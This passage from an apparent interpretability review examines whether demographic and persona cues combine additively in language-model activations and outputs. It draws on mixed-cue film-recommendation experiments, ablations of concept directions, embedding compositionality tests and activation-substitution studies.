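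The table compares the invented cases. The one-term fit uses v_A alone. The parallelism score is the cosine between the race cue's effect without the age cue and its effect with the age cue.

| Measure | Exact addition, no noise | Exact addition, noise of 0.1 | Four unrelated activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction ÷ mixed contrast | 0 | 0.43 | 1.41 |
| Cosine of v_AB with v_A + v_B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
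| Weights α and β | 1 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Two-term fit ρ | 1 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| One-term fit ρ | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Parallelism score | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |

If the noise has squared length s in each activation, and each signal has squared length 1, then both weights equal

(1 + s) / (1 + 3s)

The share explained has the same value. As the noise grows, it falls from 1 towards 1/3, its value for unrelated activations. Exact addition with a noise level of about 0.075 would give a ρ of 0.65.

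The formula also suggests a check for real compression. If the mixed and neutral prompts are equally noisy, noise alone leaves the weights equal to the share explained, so weights clearly below that share point to a real loss of effect. But this check relies on the symmetry of the invented case. It would be better to measure the noise directly, using several neutral versions of the same dialogue to see how much the activation varies with wording when no cue is present.

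### Controls on the fit

Comparing the two-term fit with a one-term fit, which uses only v_A or only v_B, tests whether the mixed contrast simply repeats one cue's effect. The relevant comparison is with the better one-term fit for each sample. Adding a vector never makes a least-squares fit worse, because its weight can be set to zero, so the improvement Yan and colleagues found in all 6,185 records is not informative in itself. The size of the improvement is informative, because an unrelated vector in thousands of dimensions would add almost nothing. But part of the improvement may come from the shared neutral prompt, which raises ρ from 0.13 to 0.18 even for unrelated activations.

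An other-sample basis replaces both single-cue contrasts with those from a different dialogue in the same condition. If the fit stays high, a general race direction and a general age direction are enough to explain the mixed contrast. Yan and colleagues found that the fit collapsed, and concluded that the linear structure is specific to each sample.

Their control changes two things at once, however. It replaces the cued activations, and it also removes the shared neutral prompt, because the borrowed contrasts subtract the other dialogue's neutral activation. To separate these changes, researchers could take the other dialogue's cued activations but subtract the original dialogue's own neutral activation. If i is the original dialogue and j the other one, the basis would be

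h_A(j) − h_0(i) and h_B(j) − h_0(i)

The next table gives the ρ to expect from each basis in three invented cases, with noise of 0.1 wherever there is a signal.

| Source of the fit | Own-sample basis | Other cued activations, own neutral | Other-sample basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neutral prompt only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Cue signals specific to each dialogue | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Cue signals common to all dialogues | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

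An other-sample basis gives zero both when the fit comes only from the neutral prompt and when it comes from dialogue-specific signals. The mixed basis distinguishes these cases. It works best when the two dialogues have the same topic, because any difference in topic enters both borrowed contrasts and lowers the fit. Yan and colleagues keep the topic fixed within each matched set but not between sets, so using their data would require either pairing similar dialogues or correcting for topic.

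A contrast borrowed from a single dialogue also underestimates how much a general direction can explain. If the race contrasts of any two dialogues have a cosine of 0.1, one contrast explains only 1% of another's squared length. The average of 50 contrasts explains about 8.5% of the squared length of a new dialogue's contrast, because the dialogue-specific parts largely cancel. A basis of averaged concept directions is therefore a fairer test of general directions than a basis of single-cue contrasts. The average should exclude the dialogue being tested, because its own contrast would inflate the fit.

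To see how high a score can be when the attributes carry no information, researchers repeatedly shuffle the attribute labels among the activations, rerun the analysis each time and compare the real score with the shuffled ones. The activations stay the same, so a high shuffled score comes from similarities among them that have nothing to do with the attributes.

Held-out combinations test whether effects estimated from some pairs of attributes predict a new pair. The strict interaction test already makes a held-out prediction, because it makes that prediction without using the mixed prompt. The free-weight test uses v_AB to choose α and β, but researchers could make its prediction held-out too by choosing the weights on one set of dialogues and applying them unchanged to another.

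### Whether an attribute keeps its direction

The parallelism score measures how similar one attribute's direction is at each level of the other. For attribute A in the four-prompt design, it is the cosine between h_A − h_0 and h_AB − h_B. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) credits the measure to Bernardi and colleagues (2020), who work in neuroscience, and describes a version for any number of two-valued attributes. With k attributes, researchers can measure A's direction at each of the 2^(k−1) settings of the others and compare these directions.

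The score is the quantity that Yang and colleagues derive from the relative size of the interaction component. It has an advantage over ρ because its two vectors come from four separate activations and share no neutral prompt, so unrelated activations give a score of about 0.

This score does not detect changes in length. In the earlier example, where a race cue's shift shrinks from (3, 0) to (1, 0) when an age cue is present, the score for race is a perfect 1. The interaction shows up only in the score for age, which is 0.89 because the age cue's shift changes direction. Researchers should therefore report the score for both attributes.

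Parallelism also predicts how well a probe transfers. Yang and colleagues consider a probe that learns to tell squares from circles using only red objects and then has to classify blue ones. If the probe's readings are roughly normally distributed, its error rate is about

Φ(−gα / 2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α is the parallelism score, and g is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, in standard deviations of the probe's readings. With g = 4, the error rate is about 2% when α is 1, 12% when α is 0.6, and 50% (chance) when α is 0.

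Neuroscientists call this kind of test cross-condition generalisation. It leaves whole conditions out of the decoder's training and tests the decoder on them. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts it with ordinary cross-validation, in which the decoder trains on some trials from every condition and is tested on the rest. A linear decoder can separate almost any grouping of a few unrelated points in a high-dimensional space, so ordinary decoding could succeed in all the invented cases above, but transfer to a new condition would fail for unrelated activations.

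Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, apply both measures to models from the Llama and Qwen families. A model is shown one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right" and is told what reward it earned. Occasionally, a hidden context switches and reverses every correct answer. A model that has learned that the answers reverse together can infer the switch from a single mistake and immediately answer the other words correctly, while a model that has only memorised the answer to each word must relearn them one by one.

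They recorded activations just before each answer and averaged them within eight conditions, defined by context, response and outcome. In sessions where the model inferred the switch, its activations resembled the abstract geometry reported in the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Middle-to-higher layers represented the hidden context most abstractly, while lower layers already identified the word.

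That comparison is only a correlation, but Zeng and Wang also intervened on the models. Training on sequences from the task raised the parallelism score by about 33% and cross-condition performance by about 13%. Training the higher layers directly towards the abstract geometry made inference 2.7 times as common. This suggests that parallel directions help with the task, although the training may also change other properties of the network.

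### Additive composition in embeddings

Most combinations in language involve more than two attributes, and researchers often lack matched neutral versions. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attributes add up in that setting by combining a held-out test with shuffled labels. It studies embeddings, single vectors that each stand for a word, a sentence or a user.

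Guo and colleagues start with two tables. Table A has a row for each item and a column for each attribute, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Table U holds the items' embeddings. Their first test is canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of attributes and the weighted sums of embedding entries that correlate most strongly with each other. A high correlation shows that the embeddings contain linear information about the attributes, but not that the attributes' vectors add up to the whole embedding.

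The second step tests addition. They remove one item and use least squares to solve AX = U for the rest, which gives one vector for each attribute. They add the vectors for the missing item's attributes and compare the sum with the item's actual embedding. They report the squared error, the cosine and how often the correct item is among the predicted vector's nearest neighbours. For a baseline, they shuffle the rows of A and repeat the procedure for each shuffle, usually 100 times, which limits the smallest possible p-value to about 0.01.

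The sentence data consist of 2,458 requests to a dialogue system, such as one for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark. Each sentence has three or four labels from a set of 47 concepts, including location, genre and theatre name. The sentences cover 90 combinations of concepts, and Guo and colleagues average the embeddings for each combination. Each test therefore predicts the average embedding of a combination left out of the fit.

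Guo and colleagues compare SBERT (a small sentence-embedding model), an embedding model from OpenAI, and Llama-2-7B. They also compare the layers of SBERT and several training stages of BERT, an older language model, using the normalised gain. This is the real cosine minus the shuffled cosine, divided by the largest possible gain (1 minus the shuffled cosine). The table's values for the OpenAI model and Llama come from the same formula.

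| Embedding | Real cosine | Shuffled cosine | Normalised gain | Correct item in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, final layer (6) | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 59% |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 52% |
| SBERT, layer 0 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% |
| SBERT, layer 2 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 61% |
| SBERT, layer 4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 66% |
| SBERT, layer 5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 62% |
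| BERT, untrained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 44% |
| BERT, 20,000 steps | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 55% |
| BERT, 100,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 55% |
| BERT, 1 million steps | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44% |
| BERT, 2 million steps | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 48% |

All three sentence models did much better than their shuffled baselines, which put the correct combination in the top five 4% to 5% of the time. Addition therefore predicts a good deal about new combinations.

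The high cosines mean little on their own. Llama's shuffled cosine is 0.82 because its sentence embeddings all point in similar directions, and the method does not subtract a neutral embedding, so whatever the sentences have in common counts towards the cosine. The data also do not clearly rank the models. Guo and colleagues note that Llama improves least on its baseline, but that baseline leaves less room for improvement. Llama has the highest normalised gain of the three models and the worst retrieval.

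Guo and colleagues report that the cosine drops abruptly at SBERT's last layer, from 0.94 to 0.78, and suggest that upper layers specialise in the training task. The shuffled baseline falls even further, from 0.83 to 0.49, which suggests that sentences in general become less alike at that layer. The normalised gain falls only from 0.66 to 0.56 and remains above its value at layer 0. Additive structure therefore peaks in the later-middle layers, but most of the apparent drop at the last layer comes from the change in the baseline. Yang and colleagues found a related trend in DINOv3, an image model, where the direction for shape became more consistent across colours in later layers.

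Guo and colleagues' normalised figures suggest that additive structure appears within the first 20,000 steps and then levels off, although they conclude that it increases steadily over training. The evidence of change is even weaker for retrieval, where the untrained network places the correct combination in the top five 44% of the time, the same as after a million steps. One likely reason is that sentences about the same concepts share words, and even random weights can carry that overlap into the embedding. Successful retrieval is therefore not evidence that training has taught a model to compose attributes.

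The study's closest parallel to demographic cues comes from film ratings. Guo and colleagues trained embeddings for 6,040 MovieLens users from their ratings alone. The correlation between embeddings and demographic attributes was up to about three times the shuffled level, and it grew by a factor of about 1.5 between 5 and 300 rounds of training. They then averaged the user embeddings within each of 14 groups (two genders by seven age bands) and predicted each group's average from the others. The predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 with the real ones, and the nearest group was the correct one 94% of the time.

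This shows that gender and age have nearly additive effects on average taste, at least as these embeddings represent it. But each group averages about 430 users, so interactions that differ between individuals could cancel out. The model is also a recommender rather than a language model, and never has to infer a user's age from text.

Results were weaker for single words. Guo and colleagues predicted the embeddings of 278 words, such as "weightily", that have several suffixes. They used word2vec, an early word-embedding model, and added vectors for the root and each suffix. The average cosine between the predicted and actual embeddings was 0.44, higher than in any of the shuffled runs, but the sum still missed much of each word's meaning.

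Some failures are to be expected, because some combinations of words mean something other than the sum of their parts. For example, "hot dog" names a food, and "Great job, you broke it again" is a sarcastic complaint. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a poor prediction does not prove that attributes interact. An attribute may be missing from the table, or the labels may overlap, as when a theatre's name reveals its location. The four-prompt design avoids much of this ambiguity because it adds or removes each cue while keeping the rest of the text nearly constant.

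## The mixed-cue dialogue experiment

Yan and colleagues applied the four-prompt design to demographic cues in five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. They tested whether the effects of the cues added up, both in the activations and in the films the models recommended.

### Dialogues and output measures

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the dialogues. For each of 50 scenarios, it produced a matched set in which the user's cues changed but the topics of the assistant's turns stayed the same. The cues follow a taxonomy from *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025). In that taxonomy, miso soup suggests an Asian user, beer suggests a man, and trips to the mall suggest an adolescent. Its neutral items include bread, water and watching films.

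A mixed dialogue has four user turns, with two cues for each of two attributes in random order. Each single-attribute control keeps the two cues for one attribute and has neutral filler in the other turns. Three races, two genders and four age groups give 26 combinations of two attributes, or 1,300 mixed dialogues over the 50 scenarios. Every dialogue ends with the same request for five films. The models always output the most probable next token, so differences between answers come from the prompts rather than from random sampling.

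Yan and colleagues measured the answers in two ways. For the embedding distance, they joined the plot summaries of the five films in each list, turned the text into a single vector with a sentence-embedding model, and took one minus the cosine between the cued and neutral vectors. This distance registers any change of theme, whether or not it fits a stereotype. For the tag rate, they had GPT-4o label each title using written definitions. The definition for "Black", for example, mentions films by Spike Lee and Jordan Peele. The tag rate is the share of the five films with a given label, and its shift is the cued list's rate minus the neutral list's.

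GPT-4o wrote the dialogues and also labelled the films, so its own associations could affect both. As a check, one of the researchers relabelled 90 titles without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The researcher and GPT-4o agreed on 93% of the race labels, 83% of the gender labels and 63% of the age labels. All eleven disagreements about age were between "adult" and "neutral". The check shows that a person can apply the definitions much as GPT-4o does, but neither set of labels is a ground truth.

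Before combining attributes, Yan and colleagues tested each of the nine groups separately, in dialogues with five cues. The cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the groups, depending on the model. Black and child cues had an effect in all five models, while White cues had no effect in any of them. A cue with no effect of its own makes for an easy test of addition in the mixed dialogues.

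### Choosing the layers

To decide which layers to study, Yan and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on the neutral dialogue, but at one layer they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the cued dialogue, and then let the remaining layers run as usual. If the model's next-token probabilities now resemble those for the cued dialogue, the replaced activation carries much of the cue's effect. They scored each layer as

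1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 0 means that the patch achieved nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully reproduced the cued probabilities. They left out the 40% of dialogues in which the cue had changed the probabilities least, since a patch there has almost nothing to reproduce.

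They kept the ten highest-scoring layers for each group of users. For a pair of attributes, they merged the relevant lists, which gave 12 to 26 layers. The scores cover only the first token of the answer, although in the dialogues that Yan and colleagues inspected, most of the divergence came from tokens that begin culturally specific titles. The method also tends to favour late layers, because the next token depends only on the last position's final state, so a patch at the end of the network always reproduces the cued probabilities.

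At the chosen layers, dialogues with longer contrasts tended to produce larger changes in the recommendations. For Black cues, the correlation across the 50 dialogues ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 for embedding distance and from 0.72 to 0.85 for tag rate, depending on the model. For White cues, which did not change the recommendations, it never exceeded 0.34 for embedding distance. The contrasts therefore appear relevant to the behaviour. But Yan and colleagues chose the layers using the same dialogues, and a more vivid cue could both lengthen the contrast and change the list without the longer contrast causing the change.

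### How well the single-cue contrasts rebuild the mixed one

The table gives each model's reconstruction fit ρ, averaged over the three pairs of attributes. This fit measures how closely a weighted sum of the two single-cue contrasts matches the mixed-cue contrast. The last column gives the average fit with both contrasts as a share of squared length.

| Model | ρ with both contrasts | ρ with the better single contrast | Squared length explained by both |
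|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 | 0.48 | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.41 | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.38 | 82% |

Across the 15 combinations of model and attribute pair, ρ averaged 0.646 and ranged from 0.576 to 0.704. With the better single contrast alone, it averaged 0.443. The better single contrast explains about 69% of the mixed contrast's squared length, and including the other raises that by about 18 percentage points. So the models do not simply drop one attribute when two are present. The high share for a single contrast also suggests that the two single-cue contrasts partly overlap, since two perpendicular contrasts of equal length would each explain half if they added exactly.

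The weights averaged below 1 in all 15 combinations. For race and gender in Llama, they averaged 0.84 and 0.80 after Yan and colleagues discarded 22 of the 300 dialogues as malformed. Noise in the contrasts lowers the weights, but in a symmetric case it lowers them only to the share of squared length explained, about 0.91 here, so something else probably contributes.

Each cue may have less effect when the other is present. Alternatively, all the cued dialogues may share something that the neutral one lacks, such as a response to any distinctive personal detail. Both single-cue contrasts would include this common part, so their sum would count it twice, while the mixed contrast might contain it only once. If the common part is half as long as each cue's own effect and perpendicular to both, and the cues' own effects add exactly, the weights are 0.83 and ρ is 0.73, not far from Llama's values.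 The published averages are not enough to distinguish this from a real weakening of each cue.

### Sums of particular texts

The mean fit fell from 0.646 to 0.095 with an other-sample basis, which takes both single-cue contrasts from another dialogue. The own-sample basis was better in all 15 combinations, by at least 0.52. The other-sample basis did about as well as the mixed contrast from another dialogue, so it explained little that was specific to the combination of two attributes.

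The way the dialogues were built helps explain the gap. A mixed dialogue might mention Kwanzaa, a particular dish, a slang phrase and a playground game. Its race-only control would mention the same holiday and dish, and its age-only control would include the same slang and game. Every cue in the mixed dialogue therefore appears in one of its controls, and all three contrasts use the same neutral dialogue. Contrasts from another scenario share neither the cues nor that neutral dialogue.

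The experiment is therefore good evidence that the contrasts of particular texts approximately add, but much weaker evidence about general concept directions. However, a contrast taken from a single dialogue understates how much a general direction could explain.

A study of behaviour gives independent reasons to doubt that different cues for a group are interchangeable. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how far each signal shifted the answer to each request. The shifts had a correlation of about 0.66 on average between different types of cue for the same race, and about 0.98 between different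 races signalled by the same type of cue.

The form of the cue mattered more than the group it pointed to. Black and White names gave almost identical shifts, so the close agreement between three largely separate lists of names doesn't establish a general effect of race. Much of that agreement probably comes from the note about the user's name, which all the name cues share. Yan and colleagues' neutral filler should remove some of this effect of form, because it makes the neutral dialogue similar in form to the cued one, but it cannot remove the effect of a cue's particular content.

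### The recommendations move less than the sum

For Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues compared the embedding distance in each mixed dialogue with the sum of the distances in its two controls. The mixed distance averaged 28% to 38% below the sum, depending on the model, so two cues together moved the recommendations about two-thirds as far as they would have if their separate effects added up. The mixed distance was below the sum in 68% to 85% of the dialogues.

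They also regressed the observed distance on the predicted one and found slopes between 0.39 and 0.49, lower than the average ratio of observed to predicted distance, which is 0.62 to 0.72. If the fitted lines have intercepts, as is usual, the shortfall grows with the size of the prediction. The observed distance can match or exceed the prediction when the cues have little effect separately, but it falls well short when their separate effects are strong. Noise in the predicted distances may explain part of this pattern, because it flattens a regression line.

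The measure itself may explain some of the shortfall, because a distance is never negative and the sum counts incidental changes to the list twice. Tag rates avoid this problem because they can rise or fall. Yan and colleagues used them to compute the interaction, which is the mixed rate minus both control rates, plus the neutral rate. For tags of the first attribute in each pair, the mean interaction was −0.0007, or less than one film in 250 lists, and none of the 90 contrasts was significant after correction for multiple tests. For tags of the second attribute, three of 90 contrasts were significant, all for age tags in Mistral's gender-and-age dialogues.

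Yan and colleagues present this near-zero result mainly as evidence that the cues do not amplify each other. It is also the result we would expect if the cues' effects add up, and it shows no sign of the shortfall of about a third that they found in embedding distance.

Few films are tagged, so the result is limited evidence. The table shows the changes from neutral in Llama's race-and-gender dialogues, counting films with any race label or any gender label.

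| Race cues | Race-tagged share, female cues | Race-tagged share, male cues | Gender-tagged share, female cues | Gender-tagged share, male cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.216 | +0.004 | +0.028 | +0.140 |
| Asian | +0.120 | −0.012 | +0.144 | +0.112 |
| White | −0.048 | −0.092 | +0.080 | +0.116 |

The race-tagged share rose by an average of only 0.03, or about a sixth of a film per list. If that were 30% below the additive prediction, the interaction would be about −0.013, or one film fewer in every 15 lists. A single contrast with 50 lists, where films are counted whole, would be unlikely to detect an interaction that small. Averaging over many contrasts is more sensitive, but positive and negative interactions can cancel out.

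### Interactions between particular groups

The same table contains clear exceptions to addition. The race-tagged share was 0.26 higher with Black cues than with White cues under a female cue, but only 0.10 higher under a male cue. The difference between these two effects, about 0.17, is the statistical interaction ψ. The gender-tagged share was lowest in dialogues that combined Black and female cues, so race content seems to have displaced gender content there.

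In five of the six combinations, lists with more race-tagged films tended to have fewer gender-tagged ones (correlations from −0.28 to −0.49), as one would expect if both kinds compete for the five places on a list. The exception was Asian and female, where some films had both tags.

Yan and colleagues tested 405 contrasts for interactions of this kind across the five models, and only 12 remained significant after correction: five in Llama, six in Qwen3-14B and one in Phi-4. All six in Qwen3-14B involve the dialogues with Black and adolescent cues, so one unusual combination could account for them. In the pooled analysis of the models, the interaction was not significant after correction.

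The experiment also tested whether two cues bring up films that combine both stereotypes. If the labels were independent, the share of films with both would equal the product of the two separate shares. The observed share was lower than this product in 86 of 130 combinations of model and user group. It was consistently higher only for race and age in Llama and Phi-4, where the excess came from single titles.

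### Removing one attribute during generation

The reconstruction test uses a separate pair of contrasts for every dialogue, so it leaves open whether a general direction for race, gender or age influences the output. Yan and colleagues tested this by ablation in their three smallest models. They averaged an attribute's single-cue contrasts over many dialogues, subtracted the part that lay along the other attribute's direction, and scaled the result to length one. Call this vector v. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced the activation h at two to six layers with

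h − α(v · h)v

When α is 1, this removes the component along v exactly. Larger values go further and reverse it, so at a strength of 5 the component is four times its original size and points the other way. (This α has nothing to do with the weight α in the reconstruction fit.)

The experiment covered 18 settings, combining three models, three pairs of attributes and two possible targets in each pair. Tags for the target attribute fell significantly in seven settings. In three of those seven, the other attribute's tags stayed almost unchanged. The table shows six of the seven, and its main figures are for the strength that reduced the target's tags most.

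| Model and attributes | Removed | Strength | Change in target tags | Change in other tags | Change in target tags at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, race and gender | gender | 5 | −0.169 | +0.004 | −0.009 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | gender | 5 | −0.039 | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B, race and gender | race | 2 | −0.030 | +0.002 | −0.017 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | age | 5 | −0.024 | +0.027 | −0.011 |
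| Qwen3-8B, race and age | race | 4 | −0.130 | −0.104 | −0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, gender and age | gender | 5 | −0.030 | −0.128 | +0.018 |

Removing race from Qwen3-8B's race-and-gender dialogues also lowered race-tagged films, by 0.092 at strength 5 and 0.019 at strength 1.

In the first row, the clearest selective case, each list loses almost one gender-tagged film on average and no race-tagged films. But the effect nearly disappears when the ablation only removes the component instead of reversing it. None of the three selective cases is significant at strength 1. They show that strongly reversing one attribute's direction can leave the other attribute's content unchanged, which is a weaker finding than showing that the attributes can be removed separately. Choosing the strength based on the results also makes the reductions look larger than they would in a fresh test.

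In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the share of race-tagged films fell significantly even at strength 1. Ablating a random direction is a weak control, because an activation usually has only a small component along that direction and removing it barely disturbs the model. Yan and colleagues therefore ran a stricter control that moved each activation along a random direction by the same amount as the real ablation. In the race-and-age dialogues, the real ablation lowered the race-tagged share by 0.060 in this run, while the matched control raised it by 0.009. In the race-and-gender dialogues, the changes were −0.018 and +0.005.

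This is the experiment's best evidence that a general direction influences behaviour. The averaged direction retains only what the dialogues have in common, yet removing it reduced race-tagged films, while an equally large random change did not. The result does not show that the directions for race and age add. Yan and colleagues found that suppressing race also reduced age-tagged films, which suggests that the two overlap or share later processing in this model.

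At strength 5, the matched random control also changed the recommendations, so some of the effect of a strong ablation is general disruption. Depending on the model, the lists kept 76% to 89% of their overlap with the original recommendations at strength 1, but only 39% to 59% at strength 5. Accuracy on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.6 percentage points at strength 1 and 2.8 points at strength 5.

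The ablation looks more effective when measured by embedding distance, with the recommendations moving away from the targeted attribute in 15 of the 18 settings. But almost any edit to a list increases its distance from every reference list, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot show which attribute an ablation has suppressed.

The choice of measure also affects how ablation compares with telling the model to ignore demographics. In embedding distance, ablation matched or outperformed the instruction in 16 of 18 settings, by a factor of up to 9.2 in Qwen3-8B. That factor compares a change of 0.055 with one of 0.006, so it mostly reflects how little the instruction did. In tag rates, the instruction worked better than ablation in four of Llama's six settings. In the race-and-gender dialogues, for example, the instruction lowered the rate of gender-tagged films by 0.076,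 while ablation did not lower it at any strength Yan and colleagues tried.

Yan and colleagues also repeated the ablation with the other two recipes for a concept direction, one starting from the mixed dialogue and the other from an explicit statement. If race and age added on average, the race-only and mixed recipes would give the same direction, so ablating race would have the same effect with either.

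In Mistral's race-and-age dialogues, the embedding distance shifted by 0.154 with the race-only recipe and 0.375 with the mixed one. In Qwen3-8B, the race-only recipe produced the larger shift, 0.306 compared with 0.113 for the mixed one. All these ablations suppressed the target, but the differences between recipes suggest an average interaction that affects the output. These differences may overstate the size of the interaction, because strong ablation magnifies small differences in direction and each recipe used its own best strength.

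### Limits of the experiment

Yan and colleagues ran every mixed-cue test on requests for films. They tested requests for books and articles only in Llama, and only with single attributes. All the dialogues are in English, and none of the models has more than 14 billion parameters. The researchers do not plan to release the cue templates, so others will be able to rerun the analysis but not regenerate the same dialogues. They also did not test whether a probe could still read an attribute after the ablation, so they cannot say whether the ablation removed the information or only stopped it from affecting the recommendations.

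The design also cannot separate a cue's topic from its demographic association. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics after real conversations with users who had reported their demographics. Topic was generally the best predictor of the answers, and probes predicted the users' demographics poorly. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342, while individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000.

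Stereotyped dialogues may therefore make demographic signals unusually strong and also different in kind. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that synthetic cues can produce internal representations quite different from those produced by natural conversation. Even if attributes add up in dialogues with two clear cues per attribute, they might not do so in ordinary chats, where the evidence is fainter and more mixed.

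Yan and colleagues cite *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) as a parallel for the gap between internal structure and behaviour. Tripathy and Buckmann gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The decisions showed no racial gap, but the internal difference between the two versions grew through the layers, and adding it back at sensitive layers reversed many decisions. The experiment shows that a model can carry an influential signal without acting on it. But it varied only one attribute, so it cannot show whether two attributes combine differently inside a model and in its output.

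Yan and colleagues have no common scale for their internal and behavioural measures, so they leave open whether the behavioural shortfall comes from the readout, from the part of the activations that the single-cue contrasts do not explain, or both.

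## Substitution experiments: putting the additive prediction back into the model

Yan and colleagues fitted weighted sums of single-cue contrasts to the mixed contrast, leaving about 12% of its squared length unexplained. A geometric fit cannot show whether that remainder affects the recommendations. It may have no effect on later layers, or it may change which of two films the model recommends next.

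The length of a change to an activation is a poor guide to its effect on predictions, even at the network's last step, where the unembedding turns the final activation into token scores. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Weilun Xu (2026) altered the final activation in ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, yet on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, nearly all the probability may lie on "cup" and "glass", so a small shift between those two scores matters more than large shifts among thousands of implausible words. The directions that the unembedding amplifies least contain much of the difference between the leading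 candidates. However, changes along these directions affected predictions more than random changes did in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model.

Substitution measures the effect of the interaction directly, in four steps:

1. Run the four prompts and record the activation at one layer and token position.
2. Compute the additive prediction, h_A + h_B − h_0.
3. Run the prompt with both attributes again, overwrite h_AB with the prediction, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
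4. Compare the output with that of the unmodified run.

The prediction differs from h_AB by exactly the interaction, so step 3 removes only the interaction at that site. Researchers could also substitute the weighted fit, h_0 + αv_A + βv_B, which would remove only the least-squares remainder. Yan and colleagues patched cued activations into neutral dialogues but ran neither test, so we don't know how much their remainder matters.

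### Combining a persona with a task

Xu ran the substitution test on prompts of the form "As X, do Y". The baseline persona was "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task was to advise someone facing a difficult decision. A small grid combined four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks: commenting on universal basic income, writing a haiku about Monday mornings and recommending a book. A larger grid combined eight occupations, each with a long description, and six tasks, giving 48 combinations.

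Xu measured the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The unmodified model first wrote ten tokens, and Xu then compared the model's token probabilities on that text with and without the substitution. Xu treated a divergence below about 0.1 as essentially no change.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the median divergence at the last prompt token on the small grid was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. The table gives the medians for all three models, with substitution at the last prompt token or at one of the first two generated tokens.

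| Model and number of combinations | Layer | Last prompt token | First generated token | Second generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| | 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| | 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 48 | 10 | 0.072 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| | 14 | 0.229 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| | 18 | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 12 | 7 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
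| | 11 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| | 15 | 0.065 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 48 | 7 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| | 15 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| | 20 | 0.198 | 0.231 | 0.279 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, 12 | 9 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| | 14 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| | 20 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.040 |

Xu concludes that persona and task combine additively in early and middle layers, near the start of the answer. The pattern holds in both model families, and no single persona or task accounts for it on the larger grid. Some of the more detailed claims are less certain. Xu reports that longer personas produced larger divergences, but at Gemma's last prompt token this is true only at layer 10, and the order reverses at layers 14 and 18. In Gemma, substitution works at deeper layers for the generated tokens than for the last prompt token, but this difference is not consistent in the Qwen models.

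The very low values in early layers are the weakest evidence for addition. If the four prompts end in the same token, as chat prompts normally do, their last-token activations start out identical, so in early layers any of the four could replace any other without much effect. An early substitution also leaves many later layers in which attention can draw information from the persona text again and restore whatever the substitution removed.

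A comparison with a deliberately wrong substitution would help. Researchers could overwrite the mixed activation with the one from the task-only prompt, which omits the persona's effect at that site, and compute

1 − KL(additive prediction) / KL(task-only activation)

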